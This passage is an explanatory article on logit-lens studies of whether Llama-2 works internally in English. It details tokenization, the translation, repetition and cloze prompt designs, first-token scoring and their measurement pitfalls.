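# Single-Token Answer Constraints in Multilingual Logit-Lens Probe Tasks

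## How the logit lens reads language from a model's middle layers

Most large language models learn from mainly English text, yet many answer competently in Chinese, German or Russian. Researchers in interpretability, the study of the internal workings of neural networks, ask whether such a model passes through English when answering in another language. They often use the logit lens, which converts the numbers in a model's middle layers into a ranking of possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). Because the lens shows one token at a time, researchers write test prompts whose answers they can recognise from one token and assign to one language. These two requirements are the single-token answer constraints, and they largely determine which languages and words an experiment can cover.

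In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) investigated Llama-2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023. Of its two trillion tokens of training text, 89.70% were English, 0.17% German and 0.13% Chinese, though even the Chinese share came to about 2.6 billion tokens. There was some reason to suspect that the models process other languages by way of English. Prompting a model to translate a question into English and work on it in English often improves its answers, and a model might have learned to do something similar internally. That would help explain its competence in languages with very little training text, but it could also mean that English grammar and metaphor influence what it writes in other languages.

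The question is still open. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied several probes to the same internal states and got conflicting estimates of the language in them. It therefore matters what each probe measures. For the logit lens, that starts with the units it reports.

### Tokens, words and bytes

A tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary before the model processes it, and the model's output is made of the same tokens. The Llama-2 tokenizer has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and uses byte-pair encoding (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *Llama 2*). This algorithm starts from small units such as single characters and repeatedly merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, until the vocabulary reaches its intended size. Frequent strings become single tokens, while rarer words are split into several.

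Vocabulary size differs a lot between model families. *AdaptBPE* (2026) reports vocabularies of 250,880 tokens for BLOOM (trained on 46 languages), about 128,000 for Llama 3, and about 50,000 for GPT-2, whose tokenizer mainly suits English. A word that is a single token for one model may therefore be split into several for another.

When a character has no token of its own, Llama-2 uses byte fallback, which represents the character by the one to four bytes of its UTF-8 encoding. Cui, Yang and Yao (2023), in *Efficient and Effective Text Encoding for Chinese LLaMA and Alpaca*, counted fewer than a thousand Chinese characters in the vocabulary of the first LLaMA, whose tokenizer Llama-2 inherited. That tokenizer split a 28-character Chinese sentence into 35 tokens. The character 学 ("study") was one token and 哲 ("wise") was three, the bytes E5, 93 and B2, so 哲学, the ordinary word for philosophy,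 took four tokens. When they extended the vocabulary with a tokenizer trained on Chinese, 哲学 became a single token.

Byte tokens carry little meaning by themselves. In the same sentence, E5 is also the first byte of 叉 ("fork"), and in UTF-8 it is the first byte of 4,096 code points, many of them used in both Chinese and Japanese. Someone who sees only E5 cannot tell which word is coming, or even which language.

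### From a prompt to a prediction

In one prompt, Wendler and colleagues list four French words with their Chinese translations: "vertu" with 德, "siège" with 座, "neige" with 雪, and "montagne" with 山. The prompt ends with "fleur", followed by the label for Chinese and an opening quotation mark. The correct continuation is 花, "flower", which has its own token in Llama-2's vocabulary.

Each token of the prompt enters the model as a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama-2 (7 billion parameters) and 8,192 in the largest (70 billion). The vector then goes through a stack of layers, 32 in the smallest model and 80 in the largest. Every layer computes an update from the vectors at the current and all earlier positions and adds it to what is already there:

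$$h_i^{(j)} = h_i^{(j-1)} + f_j\big(h_1^{(j-1)}, \dots, h_i^{(j-1)}\big)$$

Here $h_i^{(j)}$ is the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $j$, and $f_j$ is the computation in that layer. Because the update uses earlier positions, the hidden state at the final quotation mark can contain information about "fleur", the Chinese label and the pattern of the four examples.

After the last layer, the model normalises the hidden state (roughly, rescales it to a standard size) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $U$, which has one row for each of the 32,000 tokens. Multiplying the hidden state by a token's row gives that token's score, or logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The model uses the hidden state at position $i$ to predict the token at position $i+1$, so the state at the final quotation mark gives the prediction for the Chinese word.

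### The logit lens

A hidden state has the same number of entries after every layer. Nothing therefore prevents a researcher from applying the final normalisation and the unembedding to a middle layer, as though the model ended there. This is the logit lens, which dates from 2020 and first served to study GPT-2. For layer $j$ and the last prompt position $n$ it gives each token $t$ the probability

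$$P_j(t) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_n^{(j)})\big)_t = \frac{\exp\big(u_t \cdot \mathrm{norm}(h_n^{(j)})\big)}{\sum_{s}\exp\big(u_s \cdot \mathrm{norm}(h_n^{(j)})\big)}$$

where $u_t$ is the row of $U$ that belongs to token $t$ and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. One reading is thus a probability distribution over single tokens, at one position and one layer. The 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 gives 32 such readings for the final quotation mark. In some of the middle ones the top token is the English "flower", and in the last it is 花.

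*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes the model's real output as coming from the hidden state at layer $j$ plus the sum of all updates from later layers. The logit lens treats that sum as zero, so it gives the token the model would predict if its remaining layers added nothing. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains the method to non-specialists, similarly describes this as the token the model would choose if it had to produce its answer at that layer.

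Setting the sum to zero is convenient but a little arbitrary, because later layers may add something that is far from zero on average, and the unembedding works with states that already contain it. Layers can also represent the same feature differently. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) points out that training never fits the middle hidden states to the final unembedding, so readings can be poorly calibrated, especially in early layers. For this reason, it analyzes only the last ten layers.

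How much this matters depends on the model. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half of the layers of BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the lens's top token was often the input token. They also measured a systematic bias in GPT-Neo-2.7B. Averaged over a large body of text, the lens gave some tokens more probability than the model's final output did, and others less. The gap between the two averages was 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the gap between the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model was only 0.0068 bits.

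This bias makes it harder to tell whether a model uses English in its middle layers. If the over-weighted tokens in some model were English words, the logit lens would show English in those layers whatever the model was computing. The bias could more easily explain a rise in English tokens generally than a rise in the one English word that translates the correct answer, which is one reason to use prompts with a known answer.

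### Two gaps between a reading and a language

Even when the lens works well at some layer, it gives the researcher 32,000 token probabilities. These alone don't show whether the model is passing through English.

First, the lens returns tokens, while the question concerns words. If a word $w$ consists of the tokens $t_1, \dots, t_k$, its probability is a product:

$$P(w) = P(t_1)\,P(t_2 \mid t_1)\cdots P(t_k \mid t_1, \dots, t_{k-1})$$

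A reading at the end of the prompt gives only the first factor. To get the second, the researcher must append $t_1$ to the prompt, run the model again and read a hidden state at a new position, where the model is already in the middle of a word. The product for 花 has only one factor, so the reading is enough. For 哲学, the first factor is the probability of the byte E5, which 哲 shares with thousands of other characters. English has a similar problem, since the token "flow" is both a word and a possible beginning of "flower". Wendler and colleagues add up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin the intended word, which helps only where those tokens do not also begin a competing answer.

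Second, tokens have no language label. Wendler and colleagues give the example of "an", which is an article in English, the word for "year" in French and a preposition in German. The vocabulary has one token for all three, with one row in $U$ and so one score, and no calculation on that score can divide it among the languages.

One way to deal with the missing label is to sort the vocabulary by outward features. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) adds up the probability on each script, on characters that only one of two closely related languages uses, and on English-only function words (grammatical words such as "the"). When the model goes from English to Norwegian Nynorsk, probability on Latin script stays near 0.50 up to layer 15 and reaches 0.94 at layer 19, but both languages use that script. The probability on English function words is more informative. It rises from 0.012 at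 layer 16 to 0.47 at layer 22, then falls to 0.03 by layer 33. This is decent evidence of an English phase, and it requires no known answer. But function words don't show whether the model has arrived at the meaning of the answer, so the method cannot show that an English version of the answer comes before the Norwegian one.

*LinguaMap* (2026) instead reassembles whole words from the decoded tokens and passes them to a language identifier, a program that estimates which language a text is in. This addresses both gaps and suits free text where the right answer isn't known beforehand. However, the method depends on the identifier, and a word that exists in several languages is as hard for the program to classify as it is for a human reader. As with function words, a label of "English" also doesn't show whether the word was the right one.

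Wendler and colleagues write prompts whose next token is obvious from the context and belongs unambiguously to one language. For "fleur", they know before running the model that the two candidates are 花 and "flower", and that each is one token in Llama-2. Choosing the candidates in advance keeps the measurement clean, because they only have to compare two entries in every layer's distribution.

### Why not correct the lens?

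Given the calibration problems, a natural response would be to repair the lens. Belrose and colleagues did so with the tuned lens, which inserts a trained correction for each layer before the unembedding:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_j(h) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_j h + b_j)$$

The matrix $A_j$ and the vector $b_j$ map hidden states from the form they have at layer $j$ to the form the final layer would give them. Belrose and colleagues train only this correction and leave the model unchanged. They train the lens's output distribution to match the model's final one by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

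Wendler and colleagues considered the final output a self-defeating training target for this experiment, though it is sensible for most purposes. In the "fleur" prompt, the final output is 花. Suppose the hidden state at some middle layer corresponds to "flower". Training would count a correction that maps this state to "flower" as an error and one that maps it to 花 as a success, so it would push the lens to skip the English stage that the experiment is meant to detect. If a tuned lens showed no English, there might have been none, or the correction might have removed it.

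This argument is about training incentives and does not establish how large the effect is. The tuned lens applies the same correction at a given layer to all text, and Belrose and colleagues fitted theirs on general pretraining-style text, not on translation prompts. If that text is nearly all English, few examples may reward turning an English intermediate state into a Chinese output. The concern seems to have some substance, though, since Bayazit and colleagues later saw the tuned lens shift probability towards the language of the task. The plain logit lens preserves any English stage, but it also leaves the miscalibration uncorrected.

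### Information that leaves the next token unchanged

Even a perfectly calibrated logit lens would show only part of a hidden state. A token's score depends on the dot product of the hidden state and that token's row in $U$. Any part of the state orthogonal to every row would therefore not affect the scores, though later layers could still use it.

In Llama-2 no direction is invisible in this strict sense, because the rows of $U$ span the whole space. But the rows are spread unevenly. Wendler and colleagues found that a quarter of the principal components (the directions along which the rows vary most) account for half of the variance, and 54% of them account for 80%. A hidden state can therefore carry a lot of information along directions that barely affect any token's score.

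A hidden state may hold information that later positions will look up, intermediate results of a calculation, or a record of which language the answer should be in. In the "fleur" prompt, for example, the correct next token after the last token of "fleur" is a closing quotation mark, so the hidden state there could fully represent the word's meaning without any word for flower, in any language, ranking high in the reading.

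The reverse error is to assume that the model used a token because it ranked first at, say, layer 10. That token may disappear in later layers. When "flower" ranks first at a middle layer, the hidden state after unembedding is closer to that English token than to any other. The English word could be an intermediate step, or the hidden state could represent a concept shared by many languages that happens to lie near the English word. The logit lens alone cannot distinguish these explanations, though Wendler and colleagues favoured the second.

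*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, a newer tool that relaxes some of these limits. It estimates how a small change in a middle-layer hidden state affects the model's final hidden states at the same position and all later ones, averaged over a thousand prompts. It corrects for differences between layers without being fitted to the output of each prompt, and it can pick up content that the model may put into words only later. In its basic form it still has one direction per vocabulary token, so a concept that takes several tokens to write has no direction of its own.

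## The translation, repetition and cloze tasks

Wendler and colleagues presented their three tasks in August 2024 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, where the paper won an Outstanding Paper Award. Several later studies reuse the tasks with small changes, so the original design affects much of what researchers have since reported about a model's latent language, the language whose words a probe finds in the middle layers.

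Each prompt's next token must be obvious and belong to only one language. If it isn't obvious, a low probability for the expected word could just mean that the model was about to output a different, equally good answer. A prompt can meet one criterion and fail the other. For example, the next token after "It took half" is very likely "an", which is also a word in other languages, while the first word of a Chinese novel is recognisably Chinese but impossible to predict.

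### The three prompts

The translation task gives the model four solved word pairs and a fifth word to translate. The repetition task has the same layout with the same language on both sides. Here is the "fleur" prompt beside its repetition counterpart ("中文" means "Chinese"):

| Translation | Repetition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `Français: "vertu" - 中文: "德"` | `中文: "德" - 中文: "德"` | virtue |
| `Français: "siège" - 中文: "座"` | `中文: "座" - 中文: "座"` | seat |
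| `Français: "neige" - 中文: "雪"` | `中文: "雪" - 中文: "雪"` | snow |
| `Français: "montagne" - 中文: "山"` | `中文: "山" - 中文: "山"` | mountain |
| `Français: "fleur" - 中文: "` | `中文: "花" - 中文: "` | flower (the query) |

In a cloze task, the model supplies a word missing from a sentence. Wendler and colleagues show it two solved sentences and then a query. In the English version, one such prompt runs:

```
A "___" is used to play sports like soccer and basketball. Answer: "ball".
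[a second solved sentence, whose answer is "rock"]
A "___" is often given as a gift and can be found in gardens. Answer: "
```

When the test language is Chinese, the sentences are in Chinese and the expected answer is 花. Llama-2 processes text from left to right, so it could not use later words to fill a gap at the start of a sentence. The "Answer" label therefore moves the missing word to the end, after all the clues.

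Each word has one prompt, with solved examples drawn at random from the other words. The word for "snow" is therefore the query in one prompt and an example in others. Random selection also makes the examples less likely to reveal the answer, as four flower names might if the answer were also a flower.

All three prompts end with an opening quotation mark, and the lens takes its reading there. In the solved examples, a word always follows the opening quotation mark, so the next token should be the start of the answer. If the prompt stopped one token earlier, the most likely next token would be the quotation mark itself, and the reading would mostly show punctuation. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) use the same template in *Separating Tongue from Thought* and judge the model's answer by this single prediction. When the task is to translate "cloud" into French, they expect "nu", the first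 token of "nuage".

The quotation mark probably helps in two other ways that Wendler and colleagues don't discuss. The solved word pairs always have a single bare word between the marks, which discourages answers such as "une fleur", where the first token would be an article. The mark also belongs to no particular language. In some models the lens tends to return the input token, which here would be the quotation mark, and the researcher could not mistake that for a French or English word.

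### Choosing the words

To build the word list, Wendler and colleagues first searched the tokens of Llama-2 for Chinese words that take up just one token and whose English equivalent does too. Most of the words they found are nouns. They chose Chinese as their cleanest case because it has many single-token words and puts no spaces between words. In languages with spaces, the vocabulary often has one token for a word with a space in front and another for the same word without it.

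They then had GPT-4 write an English sentence beginning with each word, and replaced the word with a blank. They extended the tasks to French, German and Russian by translating the words and sentences with DeepL, a commercial translation program. Because a word on its own can have several meanings, they gave DeepL the cloze sentence as context when translating each word. "Spring", for instance, becomes "printemps" in French if it means the season and "ressort" if it means a metal coil.

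Finally, Wendler and colleagues dropped words whose translation in the sentence differed from DeepL's translation of the word alone. They attributed these mismatches to translation failures. They also dropped words that begin with the same token as their English version. The final lists contain 139 Chinese words and fewer in the other languages.

Dropping the mismatches probably also made the answers a little more obvious. If a language has two common words for a concept, DeepL may choose one for the isolated word and the other for the sentence, which removes the pair from the data. But this only catches cases where DeepL happened to be inconsistent. People never filled in the blanks themselves, so there is no direct evidence that most readers would give the intended answer.

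### What each task demands

In the repetition task, both words on each line are the same, so a model can answer by copying the first word on the query line, without using the meaning of 花 ("flower"). Wendler and colleagues call this task purely syntactic and describe the other two as semantic.

The translation task requires knowledge of a word pair, but the prompt specifies most of the rest. The label and the solved examples specify the target language, and "fleur" specifies the concept. In the cloze task, the query does not contain the answer in any language, so the model has to infer the concept from the sentence's description and then find a word for it, and several words may fit. It also has to infer the output language from the sentences.

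Bayazit and colleagues ran versions of all three tasks on Llama-2-7B and the multilingual models Aya-23-8B and Apertus-8B. Their repetition and cloze tasks each had 414 prompts in six languages. In the late layers, the probability of the word in the prompt's language peaked higher and more sharply when the model only had to copy the word than in the cloze task. In cloze, probability was more diffuse and spread over more languages, especially in Llama-2 and Aya-23. This fits the idea that cloze is harder. The scoring may also contribute, since a correct answer outside the expected list isn't counted.

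Finding English in the middle layers means something slightly different in each task. A translation prompt could itself encourage English, because so much translated text has English on one side. This is less of a concern with a Chinese cloze prompt, which contains no second language and requires no translation. Repetition is an even stricter test, because a model can copy a word without working out its meaning in any language.

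### Results for Llama-2

Wendler and colleagues tested the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama-2. For Chinese, they used 353 prompts for translation from German, French or Russian, and 139 prompts for each of the other tasks. At every layer, they recorded the average probability of the correct Chinese word and of its English version.

The three models produced similar results on the translation and cloze tasks. Neither the English word nor the Chinese word had noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Around the middle, the probability of the English word rose sharply and then declined. The probability of the Chinese word grew slowly, overtook that of the English word, and rose sharply in the last five layers. So "flower" became probable in earlier layers than 花, even when the model was translating from French to Chinese and the prompt contained no English.

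They also measured the entropy of each layer's distribution, which describes how widely it spreads probability over the vocabulary:

$$H_j = -\sum_t P_j(t)\,\log_2 P_j(t)$$

A uniform distribution over 32,000 tokens has an entropy of about 15 bits. In the early layers the entropy was about 14 bits, equivalent to an even choice among about 16,000 tokens. It dropped steeply as the probability of English rose, then stayed low, with a slight rebound while probability moved from English to Chinese. In the middle phase of the 70B model it was 1 to 2 bits, equivalent to an even choice among two to four tokens.

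A third measure, token energy, describes how far a hidden state points towards the tokens of the vocabulary at all:

$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{v}\,\|\hat{U}h\|^2 \,/\, \|h\|^2}{\frac{1}{v^2}\,\|\hat{U}\hat{U}^{\top}\|_F^2}$$

Here $v$ is the vocabulary size and $\hat{U}$ is the unembedding matrix with every row scaled to length one. The numerator is the average squared cosine between the hidden state and the token rows. The denominator is the average squared cosine among the token rows. A token energy of 100% would mean the hidden state is as close to the vocabulary as a typical token. If the token energy is low, much of the hidden state points in directions that hardly affect the next-token scores.

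For translation into Chinese, the three measures divide the 70B model's layers into three phases:

| Layers | Entropy | Token energy | Which version of the answer leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | neither |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises from 20% to 30% | Chinese |

The boundaries are approximate and come from averages over many prompts, which could hide prompts that never had an English phase. To show individual cases, Wendler and colleagues mapped the German-to-Chinese prompts in the 70B model, placing a hidden state close to a token if the lens gave that token a high probability. The English answers formed one cluster and the Chinese answers another, and the hidden states passed through the English cluster before reaching the Chinese one. The clusters also suggest that a hidden state close to one English answer gives higher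 probability to English answers in general. The map adds useful detail but isn't independent confirmation, because its distances come from the same logit lens.

Results for German, French and Russian were similar in all three tasks. Even repetition had an English phase, though a weaker one. The only exception was Chinese, where the probability of the Chinese word rose alongside that of the English one. The English phase in repetition is a bit surprising, because the model could solve the task by copying. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model may need some understanding of meaning to recognise that the task is to copy, and that this understanding lies close to English. They did not test this explanation.

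These findings date from 2024 and concern English-dominated models released in 2023. A supplementary run on Mistral-7B, from the same period, gave consistent results for Chinese. Newer and more multilingual models seem to behave somewhat differently. Bayazit and colleagues found that when Llama-2-7B translated between two non-English languages, it often kept a relatively high probability on the English word. The effect was weaker in Aya-23 and weaker again in Apertus, where the target-language word overtook it earlier. The English-first pattern is therefore best treated as a result about particular models, and its strength has to be measured again for each new one.

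### Concept space or translation into English

Wendler and colleagues explain these results by proposing that Llama-2's middle layers work in a "concept space", where a hidden state represents the idea of a flower together with other information about the prompt. In their account, the words for that idea in various languages lie near it, and the English word lies nearest because most of the training text was English. The lens therefore shows "flower" even though the model has not produced an English word. This differs from the more obvious interpretation, that Llama-2 translates "fleur" into "flower" and then "flower" into 花.

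On this account, the first phase assembles the input, for example by joining the tokens of a split word and combining words into larger units. The model isn't yet working on the next token, so the lens returns something close to noise. The second phase represents the concept. The third turns the concept into a word of the target language and discards information that no longer matters for the next token, which would explain the late rise in token energy.

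A small example shows how an English word can come first without any English in the hidden state. Suppose there are only two directions, one for language (negative for English, positive for Chinese) and one for the concept "sweet". Let the row for "sweet" be $(-0.6,\ 0.8)$ and the row for 甜, the Chinese word, be $(0.8,\ 0.6)$. These numbers are invented, though the picture follows a sketch in the paper. A middle-layer state of $(0,\ 1)$ represents the concept and is neutral about language. Its scores are

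$$\text{sweet: } 0 \times (-0.6) + 1 \times 0.8 = 0.8, \qquad \text{甜: } 0 \times 0.8 + 1 \times 0.6 = 0.6.$$

The English word scores higher only because its row has a larger component in the concept direction. If later layers move the state to $(0.8,\ 0.6)$, the score for "sweet" falls to 0 and the score for 甜 rises to 1. The lens would show English followed by Chinese, even though the state had no component in the English direction at any layer.

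The main evidence for this reading is the low token energy in layers 41 to 70. If the middle layers simply held the word "flower", one might expect the hidden state to look much more like a token. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because a model that did translate into English would still need to keep other information in the same vector, such as the instruction to answer in Chinese, and this would also lower the token energy.

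Dumas and colleagues have since tested the idea with activation patching, which copies hidden states from one run of a model into another to see how the output changes. They took five prompts for translating the same concept from German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and averaged the hidden states at the word to be translated. They then inserted the average into a French-to-Chinese prompt about a different concept. Llama-2-7B responded with the Chinese word for the inserted concept, and gave it a higher probability than when the hidden states came from a single prompt. If each language had its own representation of the concept, averaging should have interfered with the translation.

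This is fairly strong evidence that the input languages share a representation, but weaker evidence that this representation is language-neutral. The average would presumably have worked just as well if the model had first converted all five words into the same English word. The experiment mainly rules out a model with separate translation routes for each pair of languages.

Wendler and colleagues conclude that English could still count as a pivot, but in a semantic sense rather than a purely lexical one. This difference matters for what people infer about bias. If the model passed through English words, it would lose any distinction that English vocabulary lacks. A concept space that leans towards English could preserve such distinctions while still favouring English associations. The 2024 tasks and the patching experiment cannot test this, because nearly all their words name simple things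 that every language involved has a word for.

### When a sentence has more than one right answer

The first criterion is most likely to fail in the cloze task. One query describes something that people give as a gift and that grows in gardens. The expected answer is "flower", but "rose", "tulip" and "plant" also fit. Suppose that at some middle layer the lens gives "flower" a probability of 0.30, "rose" 0.25 and "plant" 0.15. These three correct English answers total 0.70, but the experiment would record only 0.30.

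Psycholinguists measure this by asking many people to complete a sentence and recording the share who give each word, known as its cloze probability. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026), which compares how repeated words affect people and language models, deliberately uses sentences with low values. In one, a man had to see his doctor about his "rash". That word has a cloze probability of 0.09, and "back", "leg" and "cough" would fit as well. For a logit-lens experiment, one would want sentences that nearly everyone completes with the same word. Wendler and colleagues report no cloze probabilities for their sentences. They do acknowledge the problem for Estonian, where Llama-2-7B never completed the cloze task, and suggest that accepting synonyms or having human experts write the sentences might have raised its score.

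Missing answers may not affect both languages equally. The Chinese words 花朵 ("blossom") and 花束 ("bouquet") both begin with 花, so any probability the model gives them would probably count towards the Chinese score, while "blossom" and "bouquet" would add nothing to the English score for "flower". For another concept, English could have the advantage. These imbalances affect the height of the two curves and the layer where they cross, so small differences between languages in the cloze results are hard to interpret.

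Later work has mostly responded by accepting more words as correct. Dumas and colleagues replaced the single translation with all the expressions they found in BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary and semantic network. For "shop" in French, they accept "commerce", "magasin" and "boutique". *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) uses their data to sum logit-lens probabilities over synonyms in 13 languages, with a threshold of 0.1 to reduce false matches.

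A longer list makes it more likely that two languages will share a token, and Dumas and colleagues had to make sure that no token appeared in more than one of the sets they compared. The lists can also include words with the wrong meaning. The procedure in *llm-lang-agnostic*, the paper's code repository (Butanium, 2024), looks up every sense of a word and collects the words that express any of those senses. The entry for "spring" could therefore include words for a season, a coil and a source of water. That is reasonable when the prompt contains only the bare word, since any of those translations might be right, but a cloze sentence normally fits only one sense.

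Synonyms also don't cover the flower example very well, because "rose" names a kind of flower and is not a synonym for "flower". The repository includes another cloze data set, which Dumas and colleagues did not use in the paper, that may do better. Each entry is a dictionary definition with the defined word blanked out wherever it occurs, along with a list of acceptable answers. A good definition of a flower should exclude a rose bush or a garden ornament more reliably than a sentence about gifts does.

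None of this seems likely to overturn the main Llama-2 result. Leaving out valid answers lowers the measured probability of a language, but it cannot create a rise in "flower" where there was none. More importantly, English also appears before Chinese in the translation task, where the source word leaves much less doubt about the concept. The translation results are therefore the better guide to when each language appears, and the cloze results are mainly useful for showing that English also appears when the task is not translation.

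## Single-token words and first-token scoring

A logit-lens experiment can require the whole answer to be one token, or only that the answer's first token be recognisable. The probability of a one-token answer is a single entry in each layer's distribution. Scoring only the first token allows answers of any length, but the entry then gives the probability of that token rather than of the whole answer.

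Wendler and colleagues chose Chinese and English words that are single tokens. For German, French and Russian, they used the translations regardless of token count, and only 45 of the 104 German words are single tokens. Their abstract describes the prompts as having a "single-token continuation", which is accurate if "continuation" means the next token. But readers could easily take it as a claim about whole words, which would be true only for Chinese and English.

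### The set of starting tokens

To score answers that may be longer than one token, Wendler and colleagues search Llama-2's vocabulary for every token that could come first in the word. They call this set Start(w), where w is the word. It includes every prefix of the word that has its own token, with and without a leading space. For Chinese and Russian it also includes byte tokens. The score for a language is the total probability of the set:

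$$P(\text{lang} = \ell) = \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{Start}(w_\ell)} P(x_{n+1} = t)$$

Here $w_\ell$ is the answer in language $\ell$, and $x_{n+1}$ is the token that follows the prompt. If the set has only one token, the sum is that token's probability, which is the simpler formula the main text gives for Chinese and English.

$P(\text{lang} = \text{Chinese})$ is only the probability that the next token could begin one particular Chinese word. The notation is a little misleading because it suggests the probability that the model is working in Chinese. If a middle layer strongly favoured some other Chinese word, the score could still be close to zero.

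Several tokens are counted for one word because the tokenizer's split depends on whether a space comes first. The version with a leading space may score higher at a middle layer even where the text has no room for a space, and counting only the expected split would miss that.

### "Flower" and 花

For each word in the pair from the "fleur" prompt, the table lists the main starting tokens included in these sums, along with some other text that the same tokens could begin.

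| Token | Counts towards | Could also begin |
|---|---|---|
| "f", with or without a space | "flower" | any other word starting with f |
| "fl", with or without a space | "flower" | "flag", "flame" |
| "flow", with or without a space | "flower" | "flow", "flowing" |
| "flower", with a space | "flower" | "flowers", "flowerpot" |
| 花 | 花 | 花生 ("peanut"), 花园 ("garden") |
| the byte E8 | 花 | 茶 ("tea"), 血 ("blood") |

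Llama-2 has no token for "flower" without a leading space. The answer in these prompts comes straight after an opening quotation mark, where English text has no space, so a model would need at least two tokens to write "flower" there. Even this seemingly ideal pair meets the single-token requirement only if the version with a leading space counts.

The byte E8 appears because 花 is encoded as E8 8A B1 in UTF-8. Like E5, the first byte of 哲, E8 begins the encodings of 4,096 code points, because the two bytes that follow supply six bits each (64 × 64). These include 花, 茶 and 血, which are all in everyday use in both Chinese and Japanese, so the byte is not enough to identify the word or the language.

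Counting the first byte, E8, as a match for 花 probably does more harm than good. Because 花 has its own token, Llama-2 would have had almost no chance to learn its three-byte spelling in training, so any probability on E8 probably belongs to another character. The first byte is still needed for a character such as 哲, which has no token and can't be scored any other way.

### Why the scores do not add up to one

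In an invented example, the spaced "flower" has a probability of 0.50 at some middle layer, "flow" 0.10, "fl" 0.06 and "f" 0.02, while 花 has 0.08 and E8 has 0.01. The English score is 0.68 and the Chinese score is 0.09, for a total of 0.77. The remaining 0.23 is on tokens that begin neither word, such as "rose", a punctuation mark or the French "une".

Wendler and colleagues point out that their scores therefore do not form a distribution over languages. I don't think this is a defect.

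In the early layers, both scores are close to zero because neither word is a likely next token yet. The two scores could add up to more than one only if a token counted towards both languages. Wendler and colleagues avoid this by dropping words that share a starting token with their English version.

### Normalising over a list of languages

Bayazit and colleagues use the same sum, which they write as $s(\ell)$, but sometimes need a proper distribution. They then divide each language's score by the total over a fixed list of candidate languages $\mathcal{L}$:

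$$q(\ell) = \frac{s(\ell)}{\sum_{\ell' \in \mathcal{L}} s(\ell')}$$

The probability curves show the raw sums, and three summary measures use the normalised values $q$. Entropy measures how evenly $q$ spreads over the languages. Dominance is the largest value of $q$. The pivot rate is the share of prompts whose top language differs from the language of the task.

In the example above, normalising turns 0.68 and 0.09 into 88% English and 12% Chinese. Scores of 0.00068 and 0.00009 would give the same percentages, even though neither word would be a serious candidate. The normalised values show which listed answer is ahead, but not whether the model is close to giving any of them.

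This matters most in the early layers. Suppose an English word has eight starting tokens, its Chinese counterpart has two, and the lens assigns equal probability to all 32,000 tokens. The raw scores are 0.025% and 0.006%, too small to see on a graph, but after normalisation English has 80%. A researcher who looked only at dominance could mistake this for a strong preference for English, although it comes entirely from the number of tokens in each set.

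Normalising before averaging can also change which language leads. If one prompt has an English score of 0.60 and a Chinese score of 0.20, and another has 0.001 and 0.009, the average raw score is about three times as high for English as for Chinese. After normalising, English has 75% on the first prompt and 10% on the second, an average of 42.5%, so Chinese leads. Normalising gives the second prompt as much influence as the first, although its two answers together have a probability of only 1%.

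The choice of candidates also affects the result, because a language not on the list always gets zero, and each added language can reduce the others' shares. Bayazit and colleagues saw something like this in a separate test on ordinary sentences, which did not use Start(w). With 21 candidate languages instead of nine, dominance was generally lower and the pivot rate higher. Some questions need normalisation, but the raw curves should accompany it. Their main graphs show the raw curves below the entropy of the full next-token distribution, so a reader can see which layers have a clear prediction.

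### What first-token scoring gets wrong

If Start(w) contains every possible first token of a word, the total probability of those tokens is an upper limit on the probability of the word. A model must produce one of them to write "flower", but it can also produce "fl" and continue to "flag". The size of the overestimate depends on how many other words begin with those tokens and how likely those words are in context.

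For a whole-word token the excess is usually small, but the probability of a short prefix can include a lot that belongs to other words. The problem is worst when the token is a single byte. The Russian word for "flower", цветок, begins with the byte D1, as does every Russian word that starts with a lower-case letter from р to я, which is about half the alphabet. Chinese words of more than one character have a milder version of the problem. The first character of 电脑 ("computer") also begins 电话 ("telephone") and 电影 ("film").

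Context reduces these errors. When a prompt contains four solved translations followed by the French word for "computer", a model that puts high probability on 电 is very likely about to write 电脑 rather than the word for "telephone". A cloze sentence about an electronic device would reduce the errors less, because several of the competing words might fit.

Words also differ in how many tokens can count toward their score. A six-letter English word has up to twelve possible starting tokens, six prefixes with a leading space and six without, though the vocabulary contains only some of them. The Start set for 花 has two members. This gives English an advantage, which is a problem because the experiment's main finding is that English comes first.

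The advantage is probably too small to explain that finding. As the noise example shows, a few extra tokens add almost nothing to a raw score when probability is spread evenly. In the layers where English leads, probability is concentrated on very few tokens, and in the published "fleur" example the top token is the whole word "flower". Plotting the whole-word token separately from the shorter prefixes would still help, since Wendler and colleagues show only their sum.

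Start(w) can also miss valid answers. The set for "flower" excludes the capitalised "Flower", because it is not a prefix of the lower-case word. Probability on "Flower" would not be counted, even though it is clearly an English word for the right concept.

The set also depends on the tokenizer, which complicates comparisons between models. A larger vocabulary may contain more prefixes of a word, or the whole word where another model's vocabulary has only fragments. Bayazit and colleagues build a new set for each model, which is necessary but does not make the scores strictly comparable. For instruction-tuned models, the chat format may add control tokens after the prompt, so they take the reading at the end of the original task text, where the answer would begin.

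### Counting synonyms

The synonym lists from BabelNet extend the same sum. Dumas and colleagues score a concept $C$ in language $\ell$ by combining the starting tokens of all its listed words, $W_\ell(C)$:

$$P(C^\ell) = \sum_{t \,\in\, \bigcup_{w \in W_\ell(C)} \text{Start}(w)} P(x_{n+1} = t)$$

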